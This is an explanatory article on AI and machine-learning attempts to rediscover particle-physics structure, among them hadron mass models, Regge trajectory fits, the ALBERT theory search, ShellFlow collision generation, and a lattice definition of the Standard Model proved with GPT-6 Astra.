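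The Gaussian process relies on nearby examples, and its predictions drift towards the average of its training data when there are none. It gives baryons with two bottom quarks an average mass of 4.3 GeV, whereas theorists expect roughly 10 GeV. The neural network learned that each heavy quark adds mass, and it extends that trend beyond the training data. It predicts masses of 9.3 to 9.4 GeV for the same baryons, still below the theoretical estimates. It also underestimates the masses of all ten excited baryons with a single heavy quark, by 331 MeV on average, although the training data include their quark combinations.

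These models cover far more particles than the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, but they are much too coarse to replace it. Even on ordinary baryons in the random test, the best of the four has a typical error of 149 MeV, about one full step in the decuplet. The Ω⁻ is about 140 MeV too light to decay into a Ξ and a kaon, so an error that large would have left experimenters unsure whether to look for a track or a resonance. Yüksel and colleagues also found that the numbers of bottom and charm quarks influence the neural network most, while isospin is among the three least influential inputs. The network has learned which quarks are heavy, but the formula describes the much finer differences within a multiplet.

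### From a cluster to a missing particle

If Abdelhaq and colleagues had removed the Ω⁻ before running their programs, the spin-3/2 group would have had nine members, the same number as each of the two meson groups, so its size would not have suggested a gap. The centre of the group would have had a mass of 1350 MeV, but this only summarises the particles present, and the mass of the Ω⁻ lies well outside their range.

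The tree of clusters is more promising because its smaller branches correspond to isospin families. A person who saw families of four, three and two particles could reasonably guess that a family of one was missing. Extending the line through the families' average masses would then give the missing particle a predicted mass of 1684 MeV. This takes a few lines of arithmetic and would have tested the groups much better than a silhouette score, because the prediction could have been wrong.

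Charge was not among the inputs, but it would have helped too. The average charge falls by half a unit from each family to the next, so the missing particle should have a charge of −1.

The pattern in the family sizes is not enough to justify the guess that one particle is missing. SU(3) also has a multiplet of 27 that can hold the same three families, but its next family down has three members instead of one. To choose between the two multiplets, a program would need a list of the multiplets that each symmetry group allows and would have to check which of the other predicted particles exist.

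Predicting how the particle decays requires information that no table of masses, spins and lifetimes contains. Gell-Mann also relied on the rule that the strong force conserves strangeness, which was inferred from particle reactions. Without that rule, a baryon of 1684 MeV could decay through the strong force into a Λ and a pion, and experimenters would have no reason to search bubble-chamber photographs for its track.

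## Arranging excited baryons by spin and mass

The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula relates the masses of hadrons that have the same spin. Regge trajectories connect hadrons with different spins. The Λ, for example, has heavier relatives with spins of 3/2, 5/2, 7/2 and 9/2, and they come close to the rule

*J* = *α*′*m*² + *J*₀

where *J* is the spin, *m* is the mass, *α*′ is the slope of the line and *J*₀ is its intercept. Abdelhaq and colleagues used decay products to group such baryons, then plotted spin against mass within each group.

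### Excited hadrons as spinning strings

The Λ(1520), named with its approximate mass in MeV, contains the same three quarks as the Λ, but its quarks also orbit one another. This motion counts towards the hadron's spin, and each extra unit of it reverses the hadron's parity, a plus or minus sign that describes how the state behaves under mirror reflection. The states along the Λ's trajectory are therefore 1/2⁺, 3/2⁻, 5/2⁺, 7/2⁻ and 9/2⁺.

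The trajectories are named after Tullio Regge, who in 1959 studied scattering by treating angular momentum as a continuous variable. According to *Regge theory in hadron physics* (Winney and Szczepaniak, 2025), Geoffrey Chew and Steven Frautschi plotted the spins of the known hadrons against their squared masses in 1962 and found nearly straight lines with similar slopes. Physicists later explained the lines by how the strong force confines quarks. *Light Meson Resonances* (2025) describes a quark and an antiquark joined by a narrow tube of force that behaves like a string. In a baryon, one end of the string can hold two quarks.

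The tension in such a string doesn't depend on its length. Suppose the string spins so fast that its ends move at nearly the speed of light. A string twice as long stores twice the energy, so it has twice the mass. Angular momentum is mass times speed times distance from the centre. The mass and distance both double while the speeds stay the same, so the angular momentum is four times as large. Spin therefore rises with the square of the mass.

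The exact calculation, for a string of tension *T* and half-length *R* with massless ends, gives *m* = π*TR* and *J* = π*TR*²/2, in units where the speed of light and ħ are 1. Eliminating *R* leaves

*J* = *m*² / 2π*T*

A slope of 0.9 GeV⁻² corresponds to a tension of about 0.9 GeV per femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres), roughly the weight of 15 tonnes. Other forces give different curves. In a hydrogen atom, for example, states of every angular momentum lie below the energy at which the electron escapes, so the plot would curve steeply upwards rather than stay straight.

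### From decay patterns to curves

Abdelhaq and colleagues grouped the well-measured baryons by their weighted decay modes, hypothesizing that excitations of the same ground state decay in similar ways. On their t-SNE map, the Λ, Σ and Ξ baryons each formed a separate group, while the nucleons (the proton, the neutron and their excited states, written N) and the Δ baryons formed two broader groups that partly overlapped. The few points outside these groups were ground states.

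Conservation laws explain most of this map. Excited baryons usually decay through the strong force, which conserves strangeness and isospin. The decay products of an excited Λ or Σ must therefore have a total strangeness of −1, and those of an excited Ξ must have −2. Isospin separates the Λ from the Σ, because an excited Σ can decay into a Λ and a pion but an excited Λ can't. Nucleons and Δ baryons both have strangeness 0, and many of them decay mainly into a nucleon and a pion. The share of these decays varies widely among nucleons, from 60 to 70 per cent for the N(1680) to only 8 to 14 per cent for the N(1720) (Takahashi, 2026). The ground-state Λ decays through the weak force, so its products differ from those of its excited relatives. The Δ(1232) should be an exception among ground states, because 99.4 per cent of its decays are strong decays into a nucleon and a pion.

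Next, the physicists plotted spin against mass for each group and saw roughly parabolic curves. They used the curves to put each stray ground state back with its excited states and to separate the nucleons from the Δ baryons. They then kept only the lightest particle at each spin and fitted a quadratic. The linear term was negligible, and the coefficient of *m*² was about 0.9 GeV⁻² for every family.

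The program's contribution ended with the map, which grouped baryons by decay pattern. The physicists acknowledge that the result "correlates more strongly with the isospin than with Regge behavior". This is respectable because the program received neither isospin nor strangeness as a column, although the decay lists treat the proton and neutron as one particle. But the Particle Data Group already names baryons by isospin and strangeness, so sorting the table by name would have produced the same families. People had the idea of looking for trajectories, chose to plot spin against mass, and decided which states to keep and what type of curve to use. The physicists thank a colleague, Luis Ibáñez, for encouraging the idea.

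Without the particles' names, the nucleons would be hard to separate from the Δ baryons on the plot, because the obvious curve mixes the two families. The lightest particles at each spin from the two groups combined are N(939), Δ(1232), N(1675), Δ(1950), N(2220) and Δ(2420). These six lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.95 GeV⁻², and they fit it better than the lightest nucleons fit their own line.

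### The Λ line

The Λ family gives the clearest line. Its five members have these masses, in round figures:

| State | Spin and parity | Mass (MeV) | *m*² (GeV²) | Mass on fitted line (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | 1/2⁺ | 1116 | 1.245 | 1108 |
| Λ(1520) | 3/2⁻ | 1520 | 2.310 | 1515 |
| Λ(1820) | 5/2⁺ | 1820 | 3.312 | 1833 |
| Λ(2100) | 7/2⁻ | 2100 | 4.410 | 2104 |
| Λ(2350) | 9/2⁺ | 2350 | 5.523 | 2343 |

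Each unit of spin adds between 1.00 and 1.11 GeV² to the squared mass. A least-squares fit gives

*J* = 0.94*m*² − 0.65

and misses none of the masses by more than about 13 MeV. The heavier masses are themselves uncertain by about that much. A table of Λ resonances from CERN gives a range of 2090 to 2110 MeV for the Λ(2100) and 2340 to 2370 MeV for the Λ(2350).

The line also supports how the physicists put the ground states back in their families. A fit to the four excited states alone predicts a spin-1/2 member at 1097 MeV. The Λ, at 1116 MeV, is much closer to this than the nucleon (939 MeV) or the Σ (1193 MeV). Extending the full line upwards predicts an 11/2⁻ state at about 2560 MeV. Abdelhaq and colleagues report no prediction of this kind, although it would have been an easy test of their curves.

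### Choosing the lightest state at each spin

Choosing the lightest Λ at each spin happens to give the correct alternation of parity, but only narrowly. At spin 5/2, the negative-parity Λ(1830) is only 5 MeV heavier than the Λ(1820) in CERN's table. At spin 7/2, the lightest candidate is the Λ(2085), which has positive parity and doesn't belong on the line. The Particle Data Group's *Λ(2085) 7/2+* (2025) gives it two stars out of four and omits it from the summary table, so requiring well-measured particles would exclude it.

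For the nucleons, the rule selects the wrong state, the N(1675). The nucleon's trajectory requires a 5/2⁺ state, which is the N(1680), at about 1685 MeV. The N(1675) is about 10 MeV lighter but has negative parity. The error barely affects the fit, since the slope is 0.86 GeV⁻² with either state, but it means the curve connects particles from different trajectories. Winney and Szczepaniak explain that a trajectory can contain only states of one "naturality", a combination of spin and parity that stays the same when spin changes by one and parity flips.

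The Δ baryons are a more serious problem. The lightest Δ of spin 1/2, the Δ(1620), is almost 400 MeV heavier than the spin-3/2 Δ(1232). If the physicists had followed their rule literally, the curve would have started with mass falling as spin increased. Based on the approximate masses in the particles' names and the best-established states up to spin 11/2, the slope would be 1.07 GeV⁻² with the Δ(1620) and 0.93 GeV⁻² without it. Abdelhaq and colleagues don't mention this case. They write that each curve begins with the ground state, so they presumably left the Δ(1620) out, but doing so requires knowing where the trajectory starts.

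The rule also mixes trajectories in the Σ family. The lightest Σ of spin 3/2 is the Σ(1385), from the decuplet, but the Σ(1670) continues the trajectory of the ordinary Σ. Choosing the lightest state at each spin up to 7/2 gives a slope of 1.05 GeV⁻². Separating the states by parity gives two lines with slopes closer to 0.9 GeV⁻².

The following slopes come from straight-line fits to states with the right parity. The fits use Takahashi's masses for the nucleons and the Δ(1232), and rounded masses for the other states.

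| Trajectory | Members | Slope (GeV⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| Λ | Λ, Λ(1520), Λ(1820), Λ(2100), Λ(2350) | 0.94 |
| Σ, octet | Σ, Σ(1670), Σ(1915) | 0.88 |
| Σ, decuplet | Σ(1385), Σ(1775), Σ(2030) | 0.90 |
| N, positive parity | N, N(1680), N(2220) | 0.96 |
| N, negative parity | N(1520), N(2190), N(2600) | 0.89 |
| Δ, positive parity | Δ(1232), Δ(1950), Δ(2420) | 0.92 |

All six are within about 7 per cent of 0.9, so the study's figure is sound. The common slope is also easier to see when states are selected by parity than by the lightest-state rule. The Ξ family adds little evidence, because any two points lie on a straight line and *Strange baryon spectroscopy in the relativistic quark model* (2015) counts at most two well-established states on each strange-baryon trajectory outside the Λ and Σ families.

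### How straight and universal the lines are

The table lists the nucleons as two trajectories because they don't fit well on one. If a single line is fitted to the lightest nucleon at each spin from 1/2 to 11/2, four of the six lie about 100 MeV off it, alternately above and below. *A rotating string model versus baryon spectra* (2014) describes this effect using two parallel lines, with the states of odd orbital angular momentum higher in mass. It reports a slope of about 0.95 GeV⁻² for the nucleons and a larger gap between the lines for the Δ baryons.

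Perfectly straight baryon trajectories would also require particles that don't exist. Under a symmetry of scattering theory, replacing *m* with −*m* turns the formula for baryons of one parity into the formula for those of the opposite parity. If the formula contains only *m*², it stays the same, so each baryon should have a partner with the same spin and mass but opposite parity. At spin 5/2, the N(1675) and the N(1680) look like such a pair. But the proton has no such partner, since the lightest nucleon with spin 1/2 and negative parity is the N(1535), almost 600 MeV heavier. *Highly Excited Mesons, Linear Regge Trajectories* (2007) notes that the trajectories could still be straight if the missing partners had zero coupling, but calls this "contrived". *Baryonic Regge trajectories with analyticity constraints* favours the simpler explanation that the trajectories bend.

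A term proportional to *m* can bend a trajectory, so the study's negligible linear term matters more than it seems. A full quadratic fit to the five Λ masses gives 0.82*m*² + 0.41*m* plus a constant, with the linear term contributing about an eighth of the rise in spin along the curve. The masses are too uncertain to clearly establish this term or rule it out. A fit to a handful of baryons can therefore show that a straight line is a good approximation, but not that the trajectories are exactly straight.

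Winney and Szczepaniak give a more general reason for expecting curvature. Resonances have widths as well as masses, so a realistic trajectory has an imaginary part, and under the rules of scattering theory it can't stay exactly linear at all energies. A departure from the usual pattern may indicate that a particle is not an ordinary combination of quarks. Winney and Szczepaniak cite an analysis in which the N(1680) and the N(1720) probably don't follow the same trajectories as other nucleons, and they report that at least one of the two resonances that make up the Λ(1405) doesn't lie on any regular trajectory.

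Physicists are still testing how universal the slope is among light mesons. *Linearity, Nonlinearity and Universality of Regge Trajectories in Light Mesons* (2026) compares the slope for orbital excitations with the slope for radial ones, in which the quarks vibrate in and out. For well-established mesons, the two slopes are clearly different when the lines are straight, but adding a nonlinear correction makes the difference statistically insignificant. A second analysis, *Advanced Statistical Analysis of Linear and Nonlinear Regge Trajectories* (2026), finds the slopes identical within experimental uncertainties. It attributes most of the apparent difference to mesons with no orbital angular momentum, which slightly distort both kinds of line. The evidence for these mesons therefore favours a common slope more than it favours exactly straight lines.

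Neither claim extends to heavy quarks. The 2015 work on strange baryons finds that slopes decrease as baryons get heavier, and that the slopes for strange baryons fall between those for light mesons and charmed baryons. For hadrons such as the J/ψ, *Configurational Information and Hadron Spectroscopy in Holographic QCD* (2026) reports that the trajectories are nonlinear, because the tension of a string with heavy ends no longer accounts for all its mass. Abdelhaq and colleagues fitted only families made of up, down and strange quarks, where a single slope works best.

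## Recovering the theory itself with AI

The NYU Abu Dhabi study comes closest to dynamics with Regge trajectories, whose slope depends on how tightly the strong force binds quarks. Abdelhaq and colleagues name three next steps: recovering quarks, inferring gauge symmetries, and finding the interactions in a Lagrangian.

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 go further towards the theory itself, but the researchers behind each one supplied part of it.

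### Writing a Lagrangian from a list of fields

Once the gauge group and the fields are fixed, rules determine which terms are allowed. One rule is that the hypercharges in each term must add up to zero. The bottom quark, for example, gets its mass from a term that combines the conjugate of the left-handed quark doublet (−1/6), the Higgs field (+1/2) and the right-handed bottom quark (−1/3).

In *Generating particle physics Lagrangians with transformers*, Koay, Enberg and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to take a list of particles and write a Lagrangian with the Standard Model's gauge symmetries. It was over 90 per cent accurate for up to six matter fields, enough for one generation of quarks and leptons plus the Higgs field.

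The network used no experimental data. An anonymous referee for SciPost Physics pointed out that the gauge group was fixed and that the inputs already distinguished left-handed from right-handed fermions. The network therefore couldn't have discovered that the weak force treats the two differently, which physicists didn't discover until the 1950s. It learned rules for a given set of particles, but someone else has to decide which particles exist.

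### How ALBERT searches for theories

ALBERT, a system that Alexander and colleagues at Brown University introduced in March 2026, also chooses the fields. It writes a theory as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 211, which covers gauge groups, particles, hypercharges, interactions and the values of constants. At each step, a grammar determines which tokens can come next. When the sequence reaches a field's behaviour under SU(3), for example, only three options are open. The probability of token *i* is

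*P*ᵢ = exp(*L*ᵢ/*T* + *M*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*L*ⱼ/*T* + *M*ⱼ)

where *L*ᵢ is the network's score for the token and *T* controls how random the choice is. *M*ᵢ is 0 for a permitted token and −∞ for any other, so forbidden tokens have a probability of exactly zero. Even with small gauge groups and at most ten matter multiplets, the grammar allows more than 10⁵⁰ sequences.

In the first of three training stages, Alexander and colleagues trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on 100,000 synthetic theories, which a program had generated by choosing at random among the permitted tokens. This taught the network what a theory looks like, but not which theories are true.

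In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning. The network generated 64 theories at a time, a program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

The score depended on three checks. Anomalies, explained below, had to cancel, the couplings had to be small enough for the usual approximations to work, and no new particle with electric or colour charge could be lighter than about 100 GeV. Within 15 rounds, over 95 per cent of the theories passed.

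The third stage added a comparison with experiment. For each theory that passed the checks, existing software derived the equations and calculated the mass of the W particle. The closer this mass was to the measured value, the higher the reward. A penalty for similar theories kept the search broad.

This last stage took ten rounds of 32 theories, or 320 in total, and produced six structurally different theories. All six contain a left-handed doublet with the quantum numbers of the top and bottom quarks, and a right-handed particle with those of the top. The fitted masses were 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV for the top quark and 146.9 ± 17.4 GeV for the Higgs boson. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) give 172.52 and 125.20 GeV, so the results are about 4 and 17 per cent too high.

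The three stages together took under an hour on one graphics processor. The figure of 320 leaves out the second stage, which allowed up to 100 rounds of 64 theories.

### Why the top quark has to be there

Alexander and colleagues gave ALBERT the complete gauge group, SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), and the electric charge, colour and mass of every matter particle that experimenters had confirmed before 1990. They left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson, and didn't specify how the known particles form multiplets. The grammar contained the rules of quantum field theory, and the vocabulary included a token for the Standard Model's value of the Higgs field in empty space.

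The only measurement used was the W mass, 80.447 ± 0.042 GeV, from experiments at the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP). This doesn't exactly follow the historical order of events, because the value comes from a 2002 report and experimenters had already discovered the top quark in 1995.

Most of the result follows from anomaly cancellation. An anomaly is a quantum effect that breaks a gauge symmetry of the classical equations, which makes the theory inconsistent. Whether anomalies cancel depends only on the charges of the fermions (here, the quarks and leptons). One condition is that the cubes of the hypercharges add up to zero, with right-handed particles counted negatively. The third generation satisfies it like this:

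| Field | Number of states | Hypercharge | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed top and bottom | 6 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| Right-handed top | 3 | 2/3 | −32/36 |
| Right-handed bottom | 3 | −1/3 | 4/36 |
| Left-handed tau and its neutrino | 2 | −1/2 | −9/36 |
| Right-handed tau | 1 | −1 | 36/36 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 |

(Each quark counts three times because it comes in three colours.)

The other conditions are enough to work out the top quark's properties by hand. Suppose the left-handed tau belongs to a weak doublet, as the electron and muon do. That doublet has hypercharge −1/2, and the hypercharges of all the doublets in a generation must add up to zero. A quark doublet with hypercharge 1/6 balances it by contributing 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. A particle's electric charge is its hypercharge plus or minus 1/2, depending on its place in the doublet, so the two quarks have charges 2/3 and −1/3. The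 bottom quark has charge −1/3, so the quark with charge 2/3 must be a new particle, the top quark.

The doublet has two left-handed quarks, so cancelling the anomaly of the colour group takes two right-handed ones. The bottom quark supplies one, and a mixed condition on colour and hypercharge gives the other's hypercharge *Y*:

2 × 1/6 − (−1/3) − *Y* = 0

The solution is *Y* = 2/3. These are the two multiplets that ALBERT's six theories share, and finding them didn't require the W mass.

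Alexander and colleagues conclude that anomaly cancellation rules out the Standard Model without the top quark. This is true if the left-handed tau or bottom quark belongs to a doublet. If neither does, each has the same hypercharge as its right-handed version, so the left- and right-handed contributions to the anomalies cancel, and the theory needs neither a top quark nor a tau neutrino. Physicists considered such "topless" models before the top was found. Alexander and colleagues don't discuss this alternative, but the W mass would exclude it. The top quark raises the predicted W mass by about half a GeV, more than ten times the measurement's uncertainty. The data therefore contributed more to the discovery of the top quark than Alexander and colleagues suggest.

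### Two masses from one measurement

The W mass depends on the top and Higgs masses through virtual particles. Near the measured values, making the top quark 1 GeV heavier raises the W mass by about 6 MeV, and increasing the Higgs mass from 125 to 147 GeV lowers it by about 10 MeV. A heavier Higgs boson can therefore compensate for a heavier top quark, so one W mass corresponds to a curve of possible top and Higgs mass pairs.

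The quoted uncertainties are also only the spread of the best fits from 100 runs of an optimisation program. The W mass was uncertain by 42 MeV. Even if the Higgs mass were known exactly, this would make the top mass uncertain by about 7 GeV, which is more than the quoted 5.0 GeV.

The choice of possible values also helped. During the search, constants could only be 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten. The top quark's mass is about 174 GeV times its coupling to the Higgs field, so couplings of 0.5, 1 and 2 give 87, 174 and 348 GeV. The check for light exotic particles excludes 87 GeV, and 348 GeV is far too heavy to fit the W mass. The spread of 5 GeV suggests that the final fits used finer steps, but the search only had to select a coupling of 1.

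The current value of the W mass is 84 MeV lower than the one ALBERT used. At a fixed Higgs mass, using the current value would lower the fitted top mass by about 14 GeV, so the close agreement was partly luck. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a single measurement can do little more than set the mass scale of particles whose other properties anomaly cancellation has already constrained. They hope to use about a hundred precise measurements from a future collider.

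### Learning from recorded collisions

ALBERT used one number that physicists had already extracted from collisions. In *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching*, Kato, Urquía-Calderón and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ShellFlow on about 820 million proton collisions recorded by ATLAS, one of the LHC's experiments. The records list the electrons, muons, photons, tau leptons and jets (narrow sprays of hadrons) in each collision, with their energies and directions.

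ShellFlow generates artificial collisions. Its inputs include the particles' types and charges and the missing momentum, which is usually a sign of neutrinos. The model generates the particles' energies and directions by starting from random values and changing them in small steps until they resemble real data. It learned these steps from real collisions mixed with noise. According to the follow-up paper *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), the network has about 3 million parameters and takes 200 steps to generate a collision.

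Kato and colleagues built in two formulas from relativity. One is the relation between a particle's energy, momentum and mass. The other gives the combined mass of several particles:

*M*² = (Σ*E*)² − |Σ**p**|²

When a Z particle decays into two muons, their combined mass is close to the Z's mass of 91.2 GeV, so a histogram of *M* for many pairs has a peak there. The histogram for ShellFlow's collisions has peaks in the right places for the Z and the J/ψ, although nobody gave ShellFlow their masses. The peaks for the three lightest Υ mesons merge into one, and those for the ω and φ mesons are missing.

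Part of the training compared the distribution of *M* in generated and recorded collisions for every pair, triplet and quadruplet of particles, which makes the peaks less surprising. Kato and colleagues therefore describe them as "fidelity rather than emergence claims". When they retrained the model without this comparison, the J/ψ and Υ peaks didn't form.

The weak mixing angle, *θ*, is better evidence. It describes how the neutral fields of SU(2) and U(1) combine to form the photon and the Z, and it affects which way the negative and positive leptons tend to fly when a quark and an antiquark annihilate. A distribution of masses contains no information about this asymmetry, and nothing in the training targeted it directly. Kato and colleagues fitted sin²*θ* to recorded and generated collisions in the same way:

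| Leptons | Recorded collisions | Generated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Muons | 0.2369 ± 0.0008 | 0.2366 ± 0.0008 |
| Electrons | 0.2379 ± 0.0010 | 0.2363 ± 0.0009 |

The generated values agree with the recorded ones within 1.2 standard deviations. All four values are 2 to 3 per cent above the accepted value of 0.2312, which Kato and colleagues attribute to the simplified formula used for the fit. That formula comes from the Standard Model, so although ShellFlow reproduced the asymmetry, calculating an angle from it required people who already knew the theory.

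The fitted Z mass is within 0.7 GeV of the accepted value. The top quark's peak in generated collisions is within one histogram bin of its peak in recorded collisions. But the centre of the peak contains 9 per cent too few collisions when the top decays entirely to jets, and the corresponding W peak contains 23 per cent too few. For top decays that produce a neutrino, the analysis uses the known W mass to reconstruct the neutrino's momentum.

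Kato and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the Standard Model can be learned from collision data. ShellFlow learned what the theory's consequences look like in a detector, but it has no list of fields and no Lagrangian. It also can't show which reactions are possible, because it receives the particle types in each collision instead of predicting them.

### Half a million formulas

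None of these systems explains why the constants of the Standard Model have the values they do. *Discovering the underlying analytic structure within Standard Model constants using artificial intelligence* (Chekanov and Kjellerstrand, 2025) looks for formulas that connect these constants. It uses genetic programming, which starts with random expressions, keeps the ones closest to a target value and recombines their parts.

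The researchers listed 18 physical constants and π. They tried to express each of the 19 numbers in terms of one or two of the others, which took 19 × (18 + 153) = 3,249 runs. To remove units, they divided all the masses by that of the ρ meson.

The search produced about 530,000 relations. Many of the simplest involve *δ*, a constant that describes a difference between the weak interactions of quarks and antiquarks. Its measured value is 1.147 ± 0.026, and the formulas include

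*δ* = π − 2 ≈ 1.142
*δ* = ln π ≈ 1.145
*δ* = *m*_τ / 2 ≈ 1.146

The first two can't both be exact, because π − 2 and ln π are different numbers. The third relies on measuring the tau's mass in units of the ρ's mass. Using the proton's mass as the unit instead gives 0.947.

Chekanov and Kjellerstrand think most of the relations, and possibly all, are coincidences. Because they wanted to assume as little theory as possible, they had no way to pick out a meaningful formula. The researchers who recovered the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula could at least reject candidates on physical grounds.

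### Tests of rediscovery and training text

Unlike PCA, a large language model that sorts the hadrons correctly may be reproducing the Eightfold Way from its training text. Removing the particles' names from the table wouldn't solve this, since a mass of 1672.45 MeV identifies the Ω⁻ just as well. Changing the masses enough to disguise them would also damage the pattern. In principle, someone could train a model only on text from before 1961, but they would have to keep out every later mention of the Eightfold Way.

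Alexander and colleagues trained ALBERT's network from scratch for this reason. They contrast ALBERT with systems such as FERMIACC, in which an OpenAI model proposes explanations for unexpected collider results. They describe ALBERT's result as "genuine theoretical reasoning" because the network had never seen any physics literature. This rules out memorised text, but ALBERT's designers knew the Standard Model when they wrote the grammar, chose the gauge group and decided what to reward, so their knowledge of the answer could still have influenced the search.

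A problem with no published solution is a more informative test of a model trained on the literature. The model can then legitimately use earlier papers as background, as any physicist would, and experts can check whether its solution is new and correct.

### A new result about the Standard Model

In October 2026, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) proposed a solution to a problem that had been open for decades. Nathaniel Craig is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra model led the detailed proof.

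Physicists usually calculate with the Standard Model by treating interactions as small corrections. This doesn't work for the proton's mass, which comes mostly from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it. For the strong force, physicists can avoid this approximation by replacing space and time with a grid, or lattice. Nobody had managed to define the whole Standard Model this way, because the weak force acts differently on left- and right-handed particles.

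The difficulty starts with the grid itself. If the points are a distance *a* apart, the simplest lattice equation for a massless fermion replaces its momentum *p* with

sin(*ap*) / *a*

This is zero at *p* = 0, as it should be, but also at *p* = π/*a*. In four dimensions there are 2⁴ = 16 such zeros, so one fermion becomes sixteen, half of them with the wrong handedness.

Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger developed overlap fermions, a method that removes the copies. But in this method, the surrounding force fields determine which fermion states count as left-handed. This leaves an undetermined phase, a complex number of size 1, for every configuration of those fields. The phases must vary smoothly, respect gauge symmetry, and not depend strongly on distant parts of the grid. Martin Lüscher showed how to choose them for simpler groups such as U(1), but his method doesn't carry over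 directly to the Standard Model's group.

Craig's solution compares grids of different spacing. It fills in the force fields smoothly between the original points, then samples them on grids with a third of the spacing, a ninth, and so on. If the fields change gradually and return to where they started, the fermion states on each grid acquire some phase, *w*. Multiplying the ratios for successive grids cancels everything in between:

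(*w*₀/*w*₁) × (*w*₁/*w*₂) × … × (*w*ₙ₋₁/*w*ₙ) = *w*₀/*w*ₙ

If the phase on the finest grid approaches 1, the product approaches *w*₀, the phase on the original grid. The comparisons therefore give a consistent rule for the phases on that grid.

For this construction to converge, the contributions from finer grids have to shrink quickly. Each step multiplies the number of points by 3⁴ = 81, so the contribution of each point must fall by more than a factor of 81. It does because the anomalies cancel, which is the same condition that led ALBERT to the top quark. Craig first proves the result for a theory with the symmetry group SU(5) and the 15 fermion states of one generation, then restricts it to the Standard Model's group.

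Craig's strategy was to refine the grid, but he couldn't prove that it worked. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), which summarises his own account, Astra suggested how to carry the force fields onto finer grids and showed that the comparisons converge. Three specialists in lattice theory, Maarten Golterman, Andreas Kronfeld and Yigal Shamir, reviewed the proof. Astra also translated the mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, which accepted all sixteen parts. Craig notes that much more than a faulty deduction can go wrong in physics, so he and his colleagues also had Astra test a similar construction in two dimensions.

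Other physicists quickly took up the result. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties and presents a variant that puts only the force fields on the grid and leaves the fermions in continuous space. Hsu had found this variant independently, and Witten lists several earlier proposals along roughly these lines. *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (2026) and *Matching lattice and continuum chiral determinants at finite volume* (2026) compare Craig's treatment of the fermions with the continuous one.

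The result isn't yet useful for simulations. Standard lattice calculations use Monte Carlo methods, which pick field configurations at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. Witten points out that chiral fermions make the weights in his variant non-positive, so they can't serve as probabilities. Craig also calls his construction one of principle rather than practice. He has still to show that it satisfies reflection positivity, a condition that helps ensure a lattice theory corresponds to a proper quantum theory. Defining the theory in continuous spacetime is a further step, and Newsroom America reports that Craig sees OpenAI's recent proof that Yang–Mills theory exists as the missing piece. (Yang–Mills theory describes gauge fields like those of the strong force.)

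Craig and Astra's work is much stronger evidence than any of the rediscoveries that AI can contribute to fundamental theory. It doesn't show that AI can derive a theory from measurements, because they started with the Standard Model's symmetry group and fields and used no experimental data. Abdelhaq and colleagues did use data, but they did not derive a symmetry group from it.

| System | Data | Theory supplied | Output |
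|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelhaq and colleagues | Particle properties and decays | Choice of particles and columns | Groups of particles |
| Koay and colleagues | None | Gauge group and fields | Lagrangian |
| ALBERT | Known particles' charges and masses, W mass | Gauge group, rules of quantum field theory | Missing particles, their masses and a Lagrangian |
| ShellFlow | 820 million collisions | Two formulas from relativity, particle types in each collision | Artificial collisions |
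| Chekanov and Kjellerstrand | 18 physical constants | Almost none | About 530,000 formulas, probably coincidental |
| Craig, with GPT-6 Astra | None | Standard Model and earlier lattice research | Candidate lattice definition |
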